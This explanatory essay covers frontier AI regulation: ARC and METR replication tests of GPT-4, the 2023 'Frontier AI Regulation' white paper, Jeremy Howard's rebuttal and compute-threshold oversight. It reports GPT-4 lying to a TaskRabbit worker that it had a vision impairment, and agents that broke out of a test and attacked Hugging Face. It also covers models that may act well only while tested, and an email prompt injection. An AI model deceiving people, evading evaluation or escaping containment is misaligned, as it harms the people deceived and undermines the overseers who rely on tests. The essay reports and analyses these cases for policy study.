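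A language model only produces text, so ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that turned the text into actions. The program ran the commands that the model wrote, showed it the results and asked for the next step. The model could also reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this program, running on a rented server with a small amount of money, could earn more, set up copies of itself and become harder to disrupt. It set the model tasks such as:

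- carrying out a phishing attack, which uses a fake message to steal a password, on a particular person;
- installing an open-source language model on a new server;
- hiding its traces on the server it was using;
- hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

ARC found the versions of GPT-4 it tested ineffective at replicating themselves. The TaskRabbit task still became famous because the model lied to a worker. When he asked, half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

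ARC's testing team, which later became a separate organisation, METR, published the full exchange because the excerpt had attracted more attention than the team expected. According to METR's *The TaskRabbit example*, ARC prompted GPT-4 to hire someone to open an account with a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. ARC supplied a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. It had not yet built a web browser for the model, so a researcher made each click and described the resulting page.

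The worker opened the account, but the model met another CAPTCHA when it tried to log in. It proposed giving the puzzle to a copy of itself, which could not have seen the image either. The researcher replaced this idea with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved one puzzle and asked his question when a second was on its way. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It later gave the worker five stars and a 10 per cent tip. The puzzle had expired by the time the model entered his answer, and the researcher ended the run.

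*AI Finds A Way* (2026) acknowledges the heavy human help but still concludes that GPT-4 was "fully capable of getting humans to do things for it". That conclusion is too strong for a run in which people chose the plan, operated the browser and helped the model when it got stuck. The run does show that GPT-4 could produce a convincing lie when lying served its task. ARC had allowed hints in order to explore abilities slightly beyond those of existing models.

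The team stopped giving such hints in its next study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The researchers built four agents, three from versions of GPT-4 and one from Anthropic's Claude, and gave each the same 12 tasks. When a model refused a task, a researcher replaced "I cannot complete this task" with "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let it continue. This kept the two kinds of evaluation separate, since the researchers were measuring the model's ability and not its willingness.

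The researchers chose tasks that they considered easier than surviving and spreading unaided, so an agent that could replicate itself should have completed most or all of them. Only nine of the 48 attempts fully succeeded, on simple tasks such as finding a password in a file system. In another attempt, an agent tried to phish a Harvard student who had agreed to take part. It researched a different person with the same name, made an unconvincing copy of the university's login page, and got stuck clicking the wrong part of a web-hosting site. The researchers concluded that the agents were far from being able to replicate on their own. A year later, a newer model scored 0 per cent across 100 trials of OpenAI's own replication tasks, although it completed some of the intermediate steps, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024).

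### Expert support in 2023

In a survey from the spring of 2023, 98 per cent of the 51 specialists who replied agreed that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should assess a model's risks before deployment. The same share supported dangerous-capability evaluations, red-teaming and outside audits of models. The survey, reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) and cited in *Coordinated Pausing*, presented 50 statements about what these companies should do.

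The researchers had invited 92 people they considered leading experts, and 25 of those who replied worked at AI companies. They admitted that they had probably favoured people they knew, and that those who replied might differ from those who did not. The 98 per cent figure therefore reflects the views of a small group already concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believed. The wording also made agreement easy, because someone can support a risk assessment without accepting any particular test or any particular consequence for failing it.

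Respondents were less supportive of involving the government. On a scale from −2 to 2, risk assessment before deployment averaged 1.9, compared with 1.1 for registering large training runs with a state body and 0.9 for notifying a state body before deployment. Company staff rated notification 0.5 on average and academics 1.5, but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. The survey asked what companies should do rather than what the law should require, so although it was good evidence of support for testing, it said little about support for a licensing agency.

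### Why a clean result proves little

Testing can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it is unable to, because someone else may find a better way. Kinniment and colleagues stressed that their results covered only the four agents they had built. A better program around the same models, or some further training, might have produced a more capable agent.

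ARC's tests of an early version of GPT-4 probably understated the abilities of the version released to the public, which ARC had not been able to test in advance. The released version completed a few more of ARC's tasks than the early one had, although OpenAI's additional training was meant to make the model more helpful and less harmful. METR (2024) later suggested adding a safety margin to test results to allow for improvements by the developer or by anyone who stole the model. This is sensible, but nobody knows how large the margin should be.

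Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) met the same difficulty with a much more capable model in 2026. AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take human experts about 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, the first version tested completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and a later version in six.

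Some of that increase could be luck, because there were so few attempts. But the later version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can noticeably change estimates of what AI can do. A law that required only one test before release would miss such changes. This supports the advice of Shevlane and colleagues to test again after updates.

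A model could recognise a test and behave well only until it was over. Shevlane and colleagues included situational awareness in their list of dangerous capabilities partly for this reason, and hoped that researchers would learn to inspect a model's internal workings instead of relying on its behaviour. Developers can also undermine a test by training a model on the questions, deliberately or by accident, so that a good score no longer shows that the model is safe. The paper compares deliberate cheating to Volkswagen's emissions scandal and suggests that auditors keep some tests secret.

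### Test scores and real harm

Tests can overstate a danger as well as miss one. OpenAI's outside testers found in 2023 that GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research into unconventional weapons compared with a search engine. But finding information is only part of making a weapon, and a model that answers questions well may be much less useful to a beginner doing the laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a randomised trial. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' filters for dangerous requests switched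 off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models, but no laboratory instructions.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the other group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the procedures before failing. When the researchers later pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

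This trial is direct evidence on the first danger that Anderljung and colleagues named, a model that lets a non-expert make a biological weapon. It suggests that the models of mid-2025 gave beginners modest help at most. But so few participants finished that the trial could not rule out a doubling of the success rate, and developers have since released more capable models. The trial also tested only novices, so it does not show how much AI would help a trained biologist.

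A similar argument has arisen over hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat a score as a forecast of damage, but a weaker reason to ignore the score, because damage also depends on who wants to attack and how well their targets are protected, and either can change after a model's release.

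Testing also carries risks. In *Managing risks of our own work*, ARC's team explains why it withheld parts of its later research. The team reports that the creator of Auto-GPT, the program Marcus had mentioned to the senators, said a description of ARC's tests had inspired him, though the team thought someone would probably have built a similar program soon anyway. Some tests in 2026 did more direct damage, including the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

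### Who runs the tests and who must act on them

OpenAI chose ARC, decided which versions of GPT-4 it could see and did not let it train the model further. A developer with this much control could pick a lenient tester or withhold the access that would reveal a problem. There is no sign that OpenAI did so to get a better result, but the public had to take that on trust. Barnes, one of the researchers behind the 2023 study, has written that METR did not intend to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

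Shevlane and colleagues thought outside testing could not replace the developer's own tests, because the developer's staff understand the model best and have the fullest access to it. They also wanted outside researchers and independent auditors to test the model, but acknowledged that few auditors were ready to do the work.

Even an honest and thorough test can't prevent a dangerous release if the developer is free to ignore it. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to test the final version of GPT-4, and do its own training on it, before anyone could reliably judge the model's ability to replicate itself. OpenAI published that statement when it released GPT-4, without waiting for those experiments, and no American law required it to wait.

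A company may still act on a bad result voluntarily. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Several developers have also written policies on what they will do when a model reaches a certain level of danger, and federal testers examine unreleased models under voluntary agreements with the companies. But a company can rewrite its policy or leave its agreement.

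Shevlane and colleagues asked policymakers to require outside audits of highly capable models and to make clear in regulation that developers should not deploy a model that poses an extreme risk. They did not say which test result should block a release or which official should decide. Anderljung, one of their co-authors, discussed binding safety standards in the July white paper.

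## The July 2023 white paper "Frontier AI Regulation"

In their white paper of 6 July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues described what developers should do at each level of assessed risk and how a government could make them comply. They did not say which agency should be in charge.

### The authors and their disclaimer

Eight of the 24 authors listed an AI company among their affiliations: four OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere's research arm. A ninth, Yonadav Shavit of Harvard, worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. The others came mainly from universities, think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and the law firm Akin Gump. Nobody from Anthropic or Meta was an author, though Anthropic's Jack Clark commented on the draft.

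A note on the first page says that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by any author's employer. The paper was therefore not OpenAI's official policy, but it was close to it, since OpenAI had proposed a similar licence to the Commerce Department three weeks earlier.

The paper defines a frontier model by the danger it could pose, but some of its authors preferred to cover any attempt to develop new and broad capabilities, since officials could then identify a covered project without first judging how dangerous it was. CSET, a security think tank at Georgetown University, later noted that the danger-based definition departs from the ordinary meaning of "frontier". As the technology advances, the definition would come to include models far behind the best. Covering those models is sensible policy despite the awkward term, because a model that can help make a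 weapon remains dangerous after a better one appears.

### Three problems

Anderljung and colleagues called their three reasons for regulating models, and not just their uses, the problems of unexpected capabilities, deployment safety and proliferation.

**Unexpected capabilities.** Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task it might perform. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, for example, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Critics have called the sudden emergence of new skills a mirage caused by all-or-nothing scoring, which gives a model no credit for getting closer to the right answer. "Frontier AI Regulation" replies that all-or-nothing results are often what matter, since a self-driving car either crashes or doesn't, and that researchers rarely know in advance which gradual measure would predict the jump.

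**Deployment safety.** Developers had to worry about outsiders as well as users who got around a model's refusals. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. For example, an email could contain hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant to send out the recipient's private data, and the assistant might follow them.

**Proliferation.** Besides the leak of LLaMA's weights within a week, the paper gives other examples of how quickly capabilities had spread:

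- Stanford researchers trained LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model to imitate ChatGPT, about three months after ChatGPT's release and for less than $600.
- DeepMind developed Gopher, which outperformed GPT-3 on many tests, about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3.
- Academics and others reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, in about two years.

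These examples vary in strength. "Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledges that they might not be typical, and that later research suggested the Stanford method did not match the larger model. DeepMind was one of the richest laboratories in the world, so Gopher shows only that a wealthy rival could catch up. The LLaMA leak is the most worrying case because anyone with suitable hardware could use the model.

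The problems can also compound one another. A developer might release a model without knowing what it could do, its safeguards might fail, and by then criminals might have their own copies. "Frontier AI Regulation" therefore proposed that regulation begin during development and continue after release.

### Standards, visibility and compliance

The proposed system had three parts. AI safety and ethics experts, researchers and consumer representatives would write safety standards, which could later become law. Regulators would gain visibility into development through company disclosures, audits and whistleblower protections. Governments would also need a way to make developers comply. Anderljung and colleagues thought governments could immediately start encouraging standards and consider improving visibility.

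They also suggested four initial standards:

1. Assess each model's dangerous capabilities and its controllability, meaning how reliably it does what its user or developer intends.
2. Have outside experts examine the model, with enough access, time and money to do it properly.
3. Decide whether and how to release the model by following a set procedure based on the assessed risk.
4. Watch for new information after release, and reassess the risk when it appears.

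Under the first standard, a capability counts as dangerous only if the model makes harm significantly more likely. A chatbot that gives instructions for making a weapon adds little risk if a search engine already provides them.

The third standard is the core of the proposal. The paper illustrates it with four levels of risk.

| Assessed risk | Example of a model | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
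| No severe risk | A chatbot that can answer elementary-school and some high-school questions about biology | Release it without further restrictions under the frontier rules |
| No severe risk found, but considerable uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person but has no new ideas | Keep the weights from high-risk parties, monitor use carefully, and reconsider after a period such as 12 months |
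| Some severe risks, but also safe uses | An assistant that can help create vaccines but, without safeguards, could also help someone defeat them | Release it with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on users and bans on certain applications |
| Severe risks that the developer cannot confidently reduce | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Do not release it, protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

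Tests can rarely prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so many new frontier models would probably start in the second row. A developer could sell access to such a model but could not safely publish its weights, because anyone, including high-risk parties, could download them. Open release would therefore have to wait even if testers had found nothing wrong.

The fourth standard also conflicts with open release, because it asks developers to be able to withdraw a model at short notice. It also asks them to repeat a lighter risk assessment regularly, perhaps every three months. "Frontier AI Regulation" calls open release "an important public good" and values the research it allows, but recommends that developers of potentially dangerous frontier models wait until they can show that release is safe. It compares this to security researchers keeping quiet about a software flaw until the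 company has fixed it. The comparison is imperfect because nobody had a comparable fix for a downloadable model.

### From self-certification to licences

The mildest way to secure compliance was self-regulation, in which companies would adopt the standards voluntarily and perhaps have an outside body certify them. "Frontier AI Regulation" said this would build useful expertise but would probably not be enough for frontier models.

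The next step was a supervisory authority that could punish violations. It could demand information, inspect premises and publicly name offenders, as American and European financial regulators do in cases of insider trading. It could also fine companies or, in serious cases, shut them out of the market. The paper's example is a company that ignores the regulator's explicit instructions and repeatedly releases models that help cybercriminals do billions of dollars of damage.

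As a last step, "Frontier AI Regulation" proposed a licence for wide deployment, as with drugs, and possibly another for development. To get a development licence, a company might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. Governments could subsidise smaller companies to help them comply.

"Frontier AI Regulation" cites two precedents for regulating development: the certificate for experimental aircraft and the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers American laboratories that handle certain dangerous germs and toxins. These laboratories must register with the government, follow handling rules, assess security risks and accept inspections. In one respect the program is a better analogy than the aircraft certificate, since a pathogen, like a model, can do harm if stolen from a laboratory that never meant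 to release it. But officials can list the pathogens they consider dangerous, while a developer starting a training run doesn't know exactly what the finished model will be able to do.

Anderljung and colleagues supported licensing only if there was evidence of a sufficient chance of large-scale harm and other approaches seemed inadequate. They did not think the models of 2023 met these conditions. They also warned that premature rules could become outdated and hard to change. A regulator without enough experts, they added, might end up serving the industry, so they suggested measures such as a waiting period before former regulators could work for the companies they had overseen.

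These conditions make the proposal much more cautious than its critics often implied. But if dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, a government that waits for evidence of danger may introduce the licence too late. "Frontier AI Regulation" mainly addressed this problem by proposing to build the standards and the reporting system early, so that officials would be more likely to notice when the conditions were met. That seems reasonable, though Congress would still have had to pass a licensing law quickly or give an agency the power in advance.

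### Jeremy Howard's reply

The most developed criticism came four days later from Jeremy Howard, a founder of fast.ai, a research institute that tries to make AI more accessible. Howard says his essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), began as a "red team" review of the white paper. Anderljung and Jade Leung of OpenAI agreed to the review and supplied drafts, and Shavit, who co-wrote the paper, helped Howard strengthen his case against it. The economics blog Marginal Revolution recommended the essay as a reminder of "basic truths" in *Jeremy Howard on AI Safety and the Age of Disenlightenment* (2023).

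Howard argues that a foundation model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, and that nobody can guarantee such a tool will never do harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to keep people away from the model itself and allow them only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. But the developer's employees would still have the full model, and could study it, retrain it, and use it to build better models faster than anyone outside.

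Howard argued that if AI progress levels off, the proposed rules would be unnecessary but do limited damage. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, the rules would leave it with a few companies and whoever can buy or steal a copy. Howard feared that this would be worse than widespread access, because these groups might become more powerful than any state, and he thought history suggested that such imbalances end in violence. He called the result the "Age of Dislightenment" because it would reverse the Enlightenment's gamble on giving ordinary people education and the vote.

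Howard also thought the restrictions would fail. Anyone who stole a model could copy it at almost no cost, and hundreds of companies could afford to train one, which he estimated would cost about $100 million. Volunteers might even train a model together over the internet, using the graphics processors in their gaming computers. To stop them, a government would have to monitor personal computers, a step Shavit himself had described in an earlier paper as "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

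He preferred to regulate how models are used. People who did harm with a model would be liable, and its maker normally would not be. Anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and the riskiest connections would need safety checks first. Governments would also secure the equipment an attacker needs, such as machines that print DNA. The white paper also proposed that DNA suppliers screen their orders, but only as an addition to rules for developers.

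Howard overstated part of this argument when he wrote that only global surveillance and the bombing of data centres could ensure the compliance the white paper sought. Such measures might be needed to make a rule impossible to break, but Anderljung and colleagues proposed audits, fines and licences for a small number of very expensive projects.

Howard's point about power is much stronger, because the restrictions would create a gap between insiders and the public even if the regulator were honest and competent. Whether the gap is worth accepting depends on how the model affects attackers and defenders. He expected most people to use powerful models to create and protect, so wide access would leave defenders in the majority. This is plausible for software, where defenders can use a model to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. It is less convincing for biological weapons, since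 an attacker might need only one success, while defenders would have to make and distribute a vaccine.

### What the white paper had already conceded

The two sides met that summer at an online event described in GovAI's *How Should Frontier AI Models be Regulated?* (2023). Anderljung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI presented the paper, and Howard and Irene Solaiman, the policy director of Hugging Face, responded. Both respondents had commented on the paper before its release. GovAI called the decision whether to regulate frontier models a "high-stake one" and promised a frank discussion of the disadvantages as well as the benefits.

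Several of the main objections were already in the paper, in a section on uncertainties. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their proposals could:

- slow useful innovation;
- concentrate power in the companies that held licences;
- give governments a power that corrupt or authoritarian leaders could abuse;
- let the industry influence the rules in its own favour;
- drive developers to countries with weaker rules.

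Howard nevertheless claimed that the paper failed to address the difference in power between people with the full model and people with a restricted service. He was only partly right, because "Frontier AI Regulation" recognised the danger of centralisation and suggested both powers to stop companies from abusing a dominant position and government support for access to low-risk systems. These remedies would help with high prices and unfair treatment of rivals. They would not remove the difference in power that Howard described, because the public would still not have the most powerful models in full.

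"Frontier AI Regulation" also conceded that its approach assumed frontier models would remain expensive. If millions of people could build one, it said, governments might do better to regulate use and protect society against attacks. That is close to Howard's position, so part of the dispute was about how the technology would develop.

### How the assumptions have held up

The assumption about cost has held up better than Howard's alternative. In 2026 the leading developers still train their models in enormous data centres, and volunteers with gaming computers have not caught up. A government that wanted to license frontier training in its own country could still find the companies the rule would apply to.

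The worry about proliferation was also justified, but the way models have spread weakens the case for an American licence. Chinese developers now publish the weights of capable models, including the two that federal testers assessed in 2026, and a licence issued in Washington would not bind them. To deal with companies moving abroad, the white paper suggested regulating the models that people in a country can use, wherever the developer is based. That could work for a foreign company selling a service to Americans, but much less well for a file that anyone can download.

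"Frontier AI Regulation" was right that models would develop dangerous capabilities, but too cautious about when. It advised regulators to assume that the next generation of models might pose severe risks. Two years later, in a trial by Hong and colleagues, leading models still gave beginners modest help at most with laboratory work. The clearest warnings came in 2026 and concerned hacking, first with Claude Mythos Preview and then with the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face.

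The attack on Hugging Face also counts against Howard's claim that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity", which he based on the argument that a model does nothing until someone uses it. OpenAI's agents did their damage during testing, before any customer was involved. Howard could fairly reply that running a model in a test is a kind of use. But a law covering only finished products in hospitals or banks would not have applied to the test, whereas a development licence could have set conditions for it.

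Howard's fear of unequal access looks more realistic than it did in 2023, even though Congress never created a licence. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, a 2026 blog post, relays press reports that OpenAI agreed, at the Trump administration's request, to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of business customers, and that Anthropic withdrew a model in response to the government. The blogger worried that an increasingly authoritarian government would use such influence to shape how models describe the world. If the reports are accurate, officials restricted access without the published standards and legal checks that a licensing law could have included. That would be closer to the abuse of power the white paper warned about than to the system it proposed.

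Supporters of the white paper's approach continued to argue that the government did too little. After Biden signed his order in October 2023, an article in Lawfare welcomed its reporting duties but complained that building an apartment block involved more public oversight than building a frontier model. Opponents have also kept making their case. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, criticised OpenAI and Meta for moving away from openness and warned of "digital feudalism", in which people cannot inspect or change the services they depend on. Howard had made the same comparison to feudalism two years earlier.

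By the summer of 2026, the argument had divided the companies. Willison reports that Anthropic did not sign a public letter that invoked the tradition of open-source software. Three days later, the company published its own position, in which Amodei said that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models but warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

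A compromise may be harder to write into law than that position suggests. According to thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, no bill can both let anyone publish any model, whatever officials think of it, and deal with catastrophic risks. That claim is correct for models in the bottom row of the white paper's table, because one public copy would defeat the rule. It does not apply to models in the top row, which developers could publish freely. The hardest choice concerns the second row, because a government would have to restrict open release without evidence that the model was dangerous.

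## Compute thresholds and reporting duties

A rule that restricts frontier models, or just requires developers to report them, has to define which models it covers. Ideally, developers would know whether a model is covered before they train it, when nobody can test it yet. In the summer of 2023, Anthropic and then Anderljung and colleagues suggested a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Both offered 10^26 operations as a possible figure. Biden's executive order used that figure in October 2023 to determine who had to report. California and New York have since put it into law, and Illinois legislators have passed a bill that uses it.

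### Why computing power

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of the idea in *Training Compute Thresholds*. A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will need before training it, because a large run can occupy tens of thousands of chips and companies budget for it carefully. Tests for dangerous capabilities can't be run until there is a model to test, which is too late for rules on matters such as security during training.

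Compute also correlates loosely with a model's ability. As developers use more compute, a model's loss (a measure of its errors in predicting text) falls in a regular pattern called a scaling law. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks, and more capable models can do more harm when people misuse them or rely on them too heavily. Each step in this reasoning has exceptions. Some skills appear suddenly, a few get worse with scale, and the danger a skill poses depends on who wants to attack and how well their targets can defend themselves. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

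Few organisations can afford to cross a high threshold. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million and of 10^25 at about $7 million. Their figures cover only chip rental for the final training run, at an optimistic price. Anderljung and colleagues thought 10^26 would cost nearly $100 million or more. At that price, universities and most start-ups fall outside the rule without a separate exemption. This protection weakens over time, however, because the computing power a dollar buys on AI chips had been doubling about every two years.

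Compute is also harder to fake than a test score. A developer could train a model to do badly on a particular benchmark while keeping its other abilities, but cutting the compute usually makes the whole model worse. A cloud company that rents out the chips can also check how much compute was used without seeing the developer's code or data.

### From parameters and tokens to operations

For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

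C ≈ 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the total number of operations used in training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and learning from the error takes about four more.

DeepMind's Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) lists 5.76 × 10^23, so the formula's estimate is close.

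Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which its developers found to be roughly the best use of a fixed amount of compute. With D equal to 20N, the formula becomes C ≈ 120N². A model trained this way reaches 10^26 operations at about 0.9 trillion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. Since compute grows with the square of model size, a model trained with 10^25 operations would still have about 290 billion parameters, nearly a third as many. Developers can also choose another ratio. A model with half the parameters and twice the data uses the same compute, so a compute threshold does not correspond to any one model size.

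Biden's order (official text on govinfo) also required owners of large computing clusters to report their location and computing power. The duty covered clusters that were in one data centre, had fast network links and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. That is about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at the speed Shavit assumes for them. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. If the cluster achieved 40 per cent of its maximum speed, it would need about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. A cluster a tenth as large could do the same work in under ten months, and its owner would not have to report the hardware, though the developer would still have to report the model.

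Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, the most capable model on the market when Biden signed the order, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the American threshold. Heim and Koessler knew of no official report of a model above the threshold by July 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, after Trump had revoked the order. Its training took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations, or about 133 days on the same hypothetical cluster. Neither estimate is exact, but GPT-4's would have to be too low by a factor of five for the model to reach the threshold.

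### The white paper's search for a definition

In an appendix to their white paper, Anderljung and colleagues discussed legal definitions of frontier AI and found none fully satisfying. They wanted a definition that was precise, easy to apply and open to revision, and that covered only models with a real chance of being dangerous. Developers also had to be able to apply it to models they were still planning, which favoured a definition based on a model's ingredients (data, algorithms and compute) over one based on test results.

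Anderljung and colleagues used a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute in two ways. Regulators could treat any foundation model above it as potentially dangerous, or they could exempt every model below it and decide separately what to do about the rest. The exemption is easier to defend because it rests on the claim that models trained with less compute add little to the overall risk. Treating models above the threshold as potentially dangerous requires some evidence that such models are dangerous, and Anderljung and colleagues had none for the models of 2023.

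They expected better algorithms to produce more capable models with the same compute, so a fixed threshold would gradually let more dangerous models through. One remedy was to lower the threshold by a formula based on new models' benchmark scores, much as American law adjusts some sums of money for inflation. They also noted that a developer could publish a model trained just below the threshold and somebody else could continue training it past that point. To prevent this, they suggested minimal rules on publishing models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold compute. The lower figure, 10^24 operations, is less than twice what Chinchilla used, so a rule set there would have brought many more developers under the law.

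The main proposed alternative to a compute threshold, like the licence OpenAI had suggested in June, would cover only models likely to be more capable than the best one already shown to be safe. A new model can surpass an old one with less compute if it uses a better algorithm or dataset. Officials would have had to study each company's technical secrets to tell which differences mattered, making this rule much harder to administer than a compute threshold.

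### Catching a developer who does not report

An honest company can calculate its own compute and send in the result. To catch a dishonest one, Shavit proposed in March 2023 to put the check into the chips. His scheme, which he designed for international agreements as well as domestic rules, has three parts:

- At random moments, software built into each chip copies the piece of the model held in its memory and records a hash, a short code that identifies the copy without revealing it.
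- The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data and settings, and inspectors confirm that this record would really have produced the copies.
- Governments track advanced chips from the few companies that make them, so that nobody can train a model on a secret stock.

Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly spreads a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations over a year. The run occupies about 4,000 chips, or 4 per cent of the stock. If each chip makes a copy every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of those 4,000 will have made one in any given month. An inspector who picks a chip at random therefore has about a 3.8 per cent chance of finding evidence. The chance that n inspections all miss the run is (1 − 0.038)^n, which falls to 10 per cent after about 60 inspections.

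Sixty inspections a year is modest for a company of that size. Shavit calculated that catching a run as small as Chinchilla's with the same confidence would take about 13,300 inspections a year, because so few chips would take part. The method therefore works best on the very large runs that a threshold is meant to identify. He estimated that about 232 inspectors could police runs of 10^25 operations across a world stock of ten million chips, compared with the 280 active inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

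Shavit's scheme was not ready for use. Manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and he knew of no simple way for a chip to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. He presented the design as a list of technical problems for others to solve. Officials who wanted to find large training runs in 2023 needed a simpler method.

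### Know-your-customer checks by cloud providers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) developed in detail an idea that Microsoft and the Future of Life Institute had already proposed. Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, so they can estimate the approximate number of operations from a customer's bill. Egan and Heim proposed setting the first threshold at about the compute used to train GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2, a level that only a handful of models had reached.

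Before a customer crossed the threshold, the cloud provider would have to:

- verify the company's registration, directors and senior managers, and anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25 per cent of it;
- ask in general terms what the computing power was for;
- compare the names with government lists, such as the Entity List of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions;
- watch for changes in use that did not fit the stated purpose;
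- keep records, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government.

A customer might match such a profile if the source of its money is unclear, or if it asks for far more compute than the best existing models needed. The provider would keep other customers' details on file. This duty is lighter than registration, under which the government would learn of every large training run. Unlike exported chips, which nobody can recall, rented chips can be cut off by the provider at any time, so the duty also gives officials a power that export controls lack.

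Egan and Heim based the scheme on banking regulation and openly described the problems it had there. American banks must report large transactions, and customers responded by splitting payments to stay under the $10,000 threshold, a practice called structuring. Regulators hardly enforced the reporting rules from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. A developer could similarly split a training run among several cloud companies. The companies could share information to catch this, but competition law might restrict what they told one another. Splitting a training run is harder than splitting a payment, since the chips have to exchange data constantly and work best side by side.

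A more serious gap was that a rule for cloud providers alone would not have covered companies training models in their own data centres. Google and Meta both had large data centres, so a start-up renting computing power would have faced closer monitoring than either of them. Egan and Heim recognised this and suggested that companies with their own data centres might monitor their own use and keep similar records.

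Biden's order adopted a narrower version, telling the Commerce Department to propose a rule under which American cloud providers would report foreign customers who trained large models, with an initial threshold of 10^26 operations. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied checks to customers renting enough computing power to train a covered model. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* notes that both this bill and the Commerce Department's later proposal relied on compute thresholds to avoid burdening every customer. These checks would therefore also become less effective if the threshold became a worse guide to danger.

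### Hooker's case against the thresholds

Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the language model developer Cohere, concluded in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She pointed out that neither the American nor the European authorities had explained why they chose 10^26 or 10^25. She doubted that anyone could have justified the choice, because researchers could not say at what scale a given dangerous ability would appear.

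On a public leaderboard for openly available models, the best score for a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 easily outperformed Falcon, which has 180 billion parameters. Hooker attributed such gains to cleaner data and better training methods. But she was comparing parameter counts, and training compute also depends on the amount of data (C ≈ 6ND). An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 22 times as much text as a 180-billion-parameter model uses about the same amount of compute. The comparison therefore does not show how much compute the smaller model saved.

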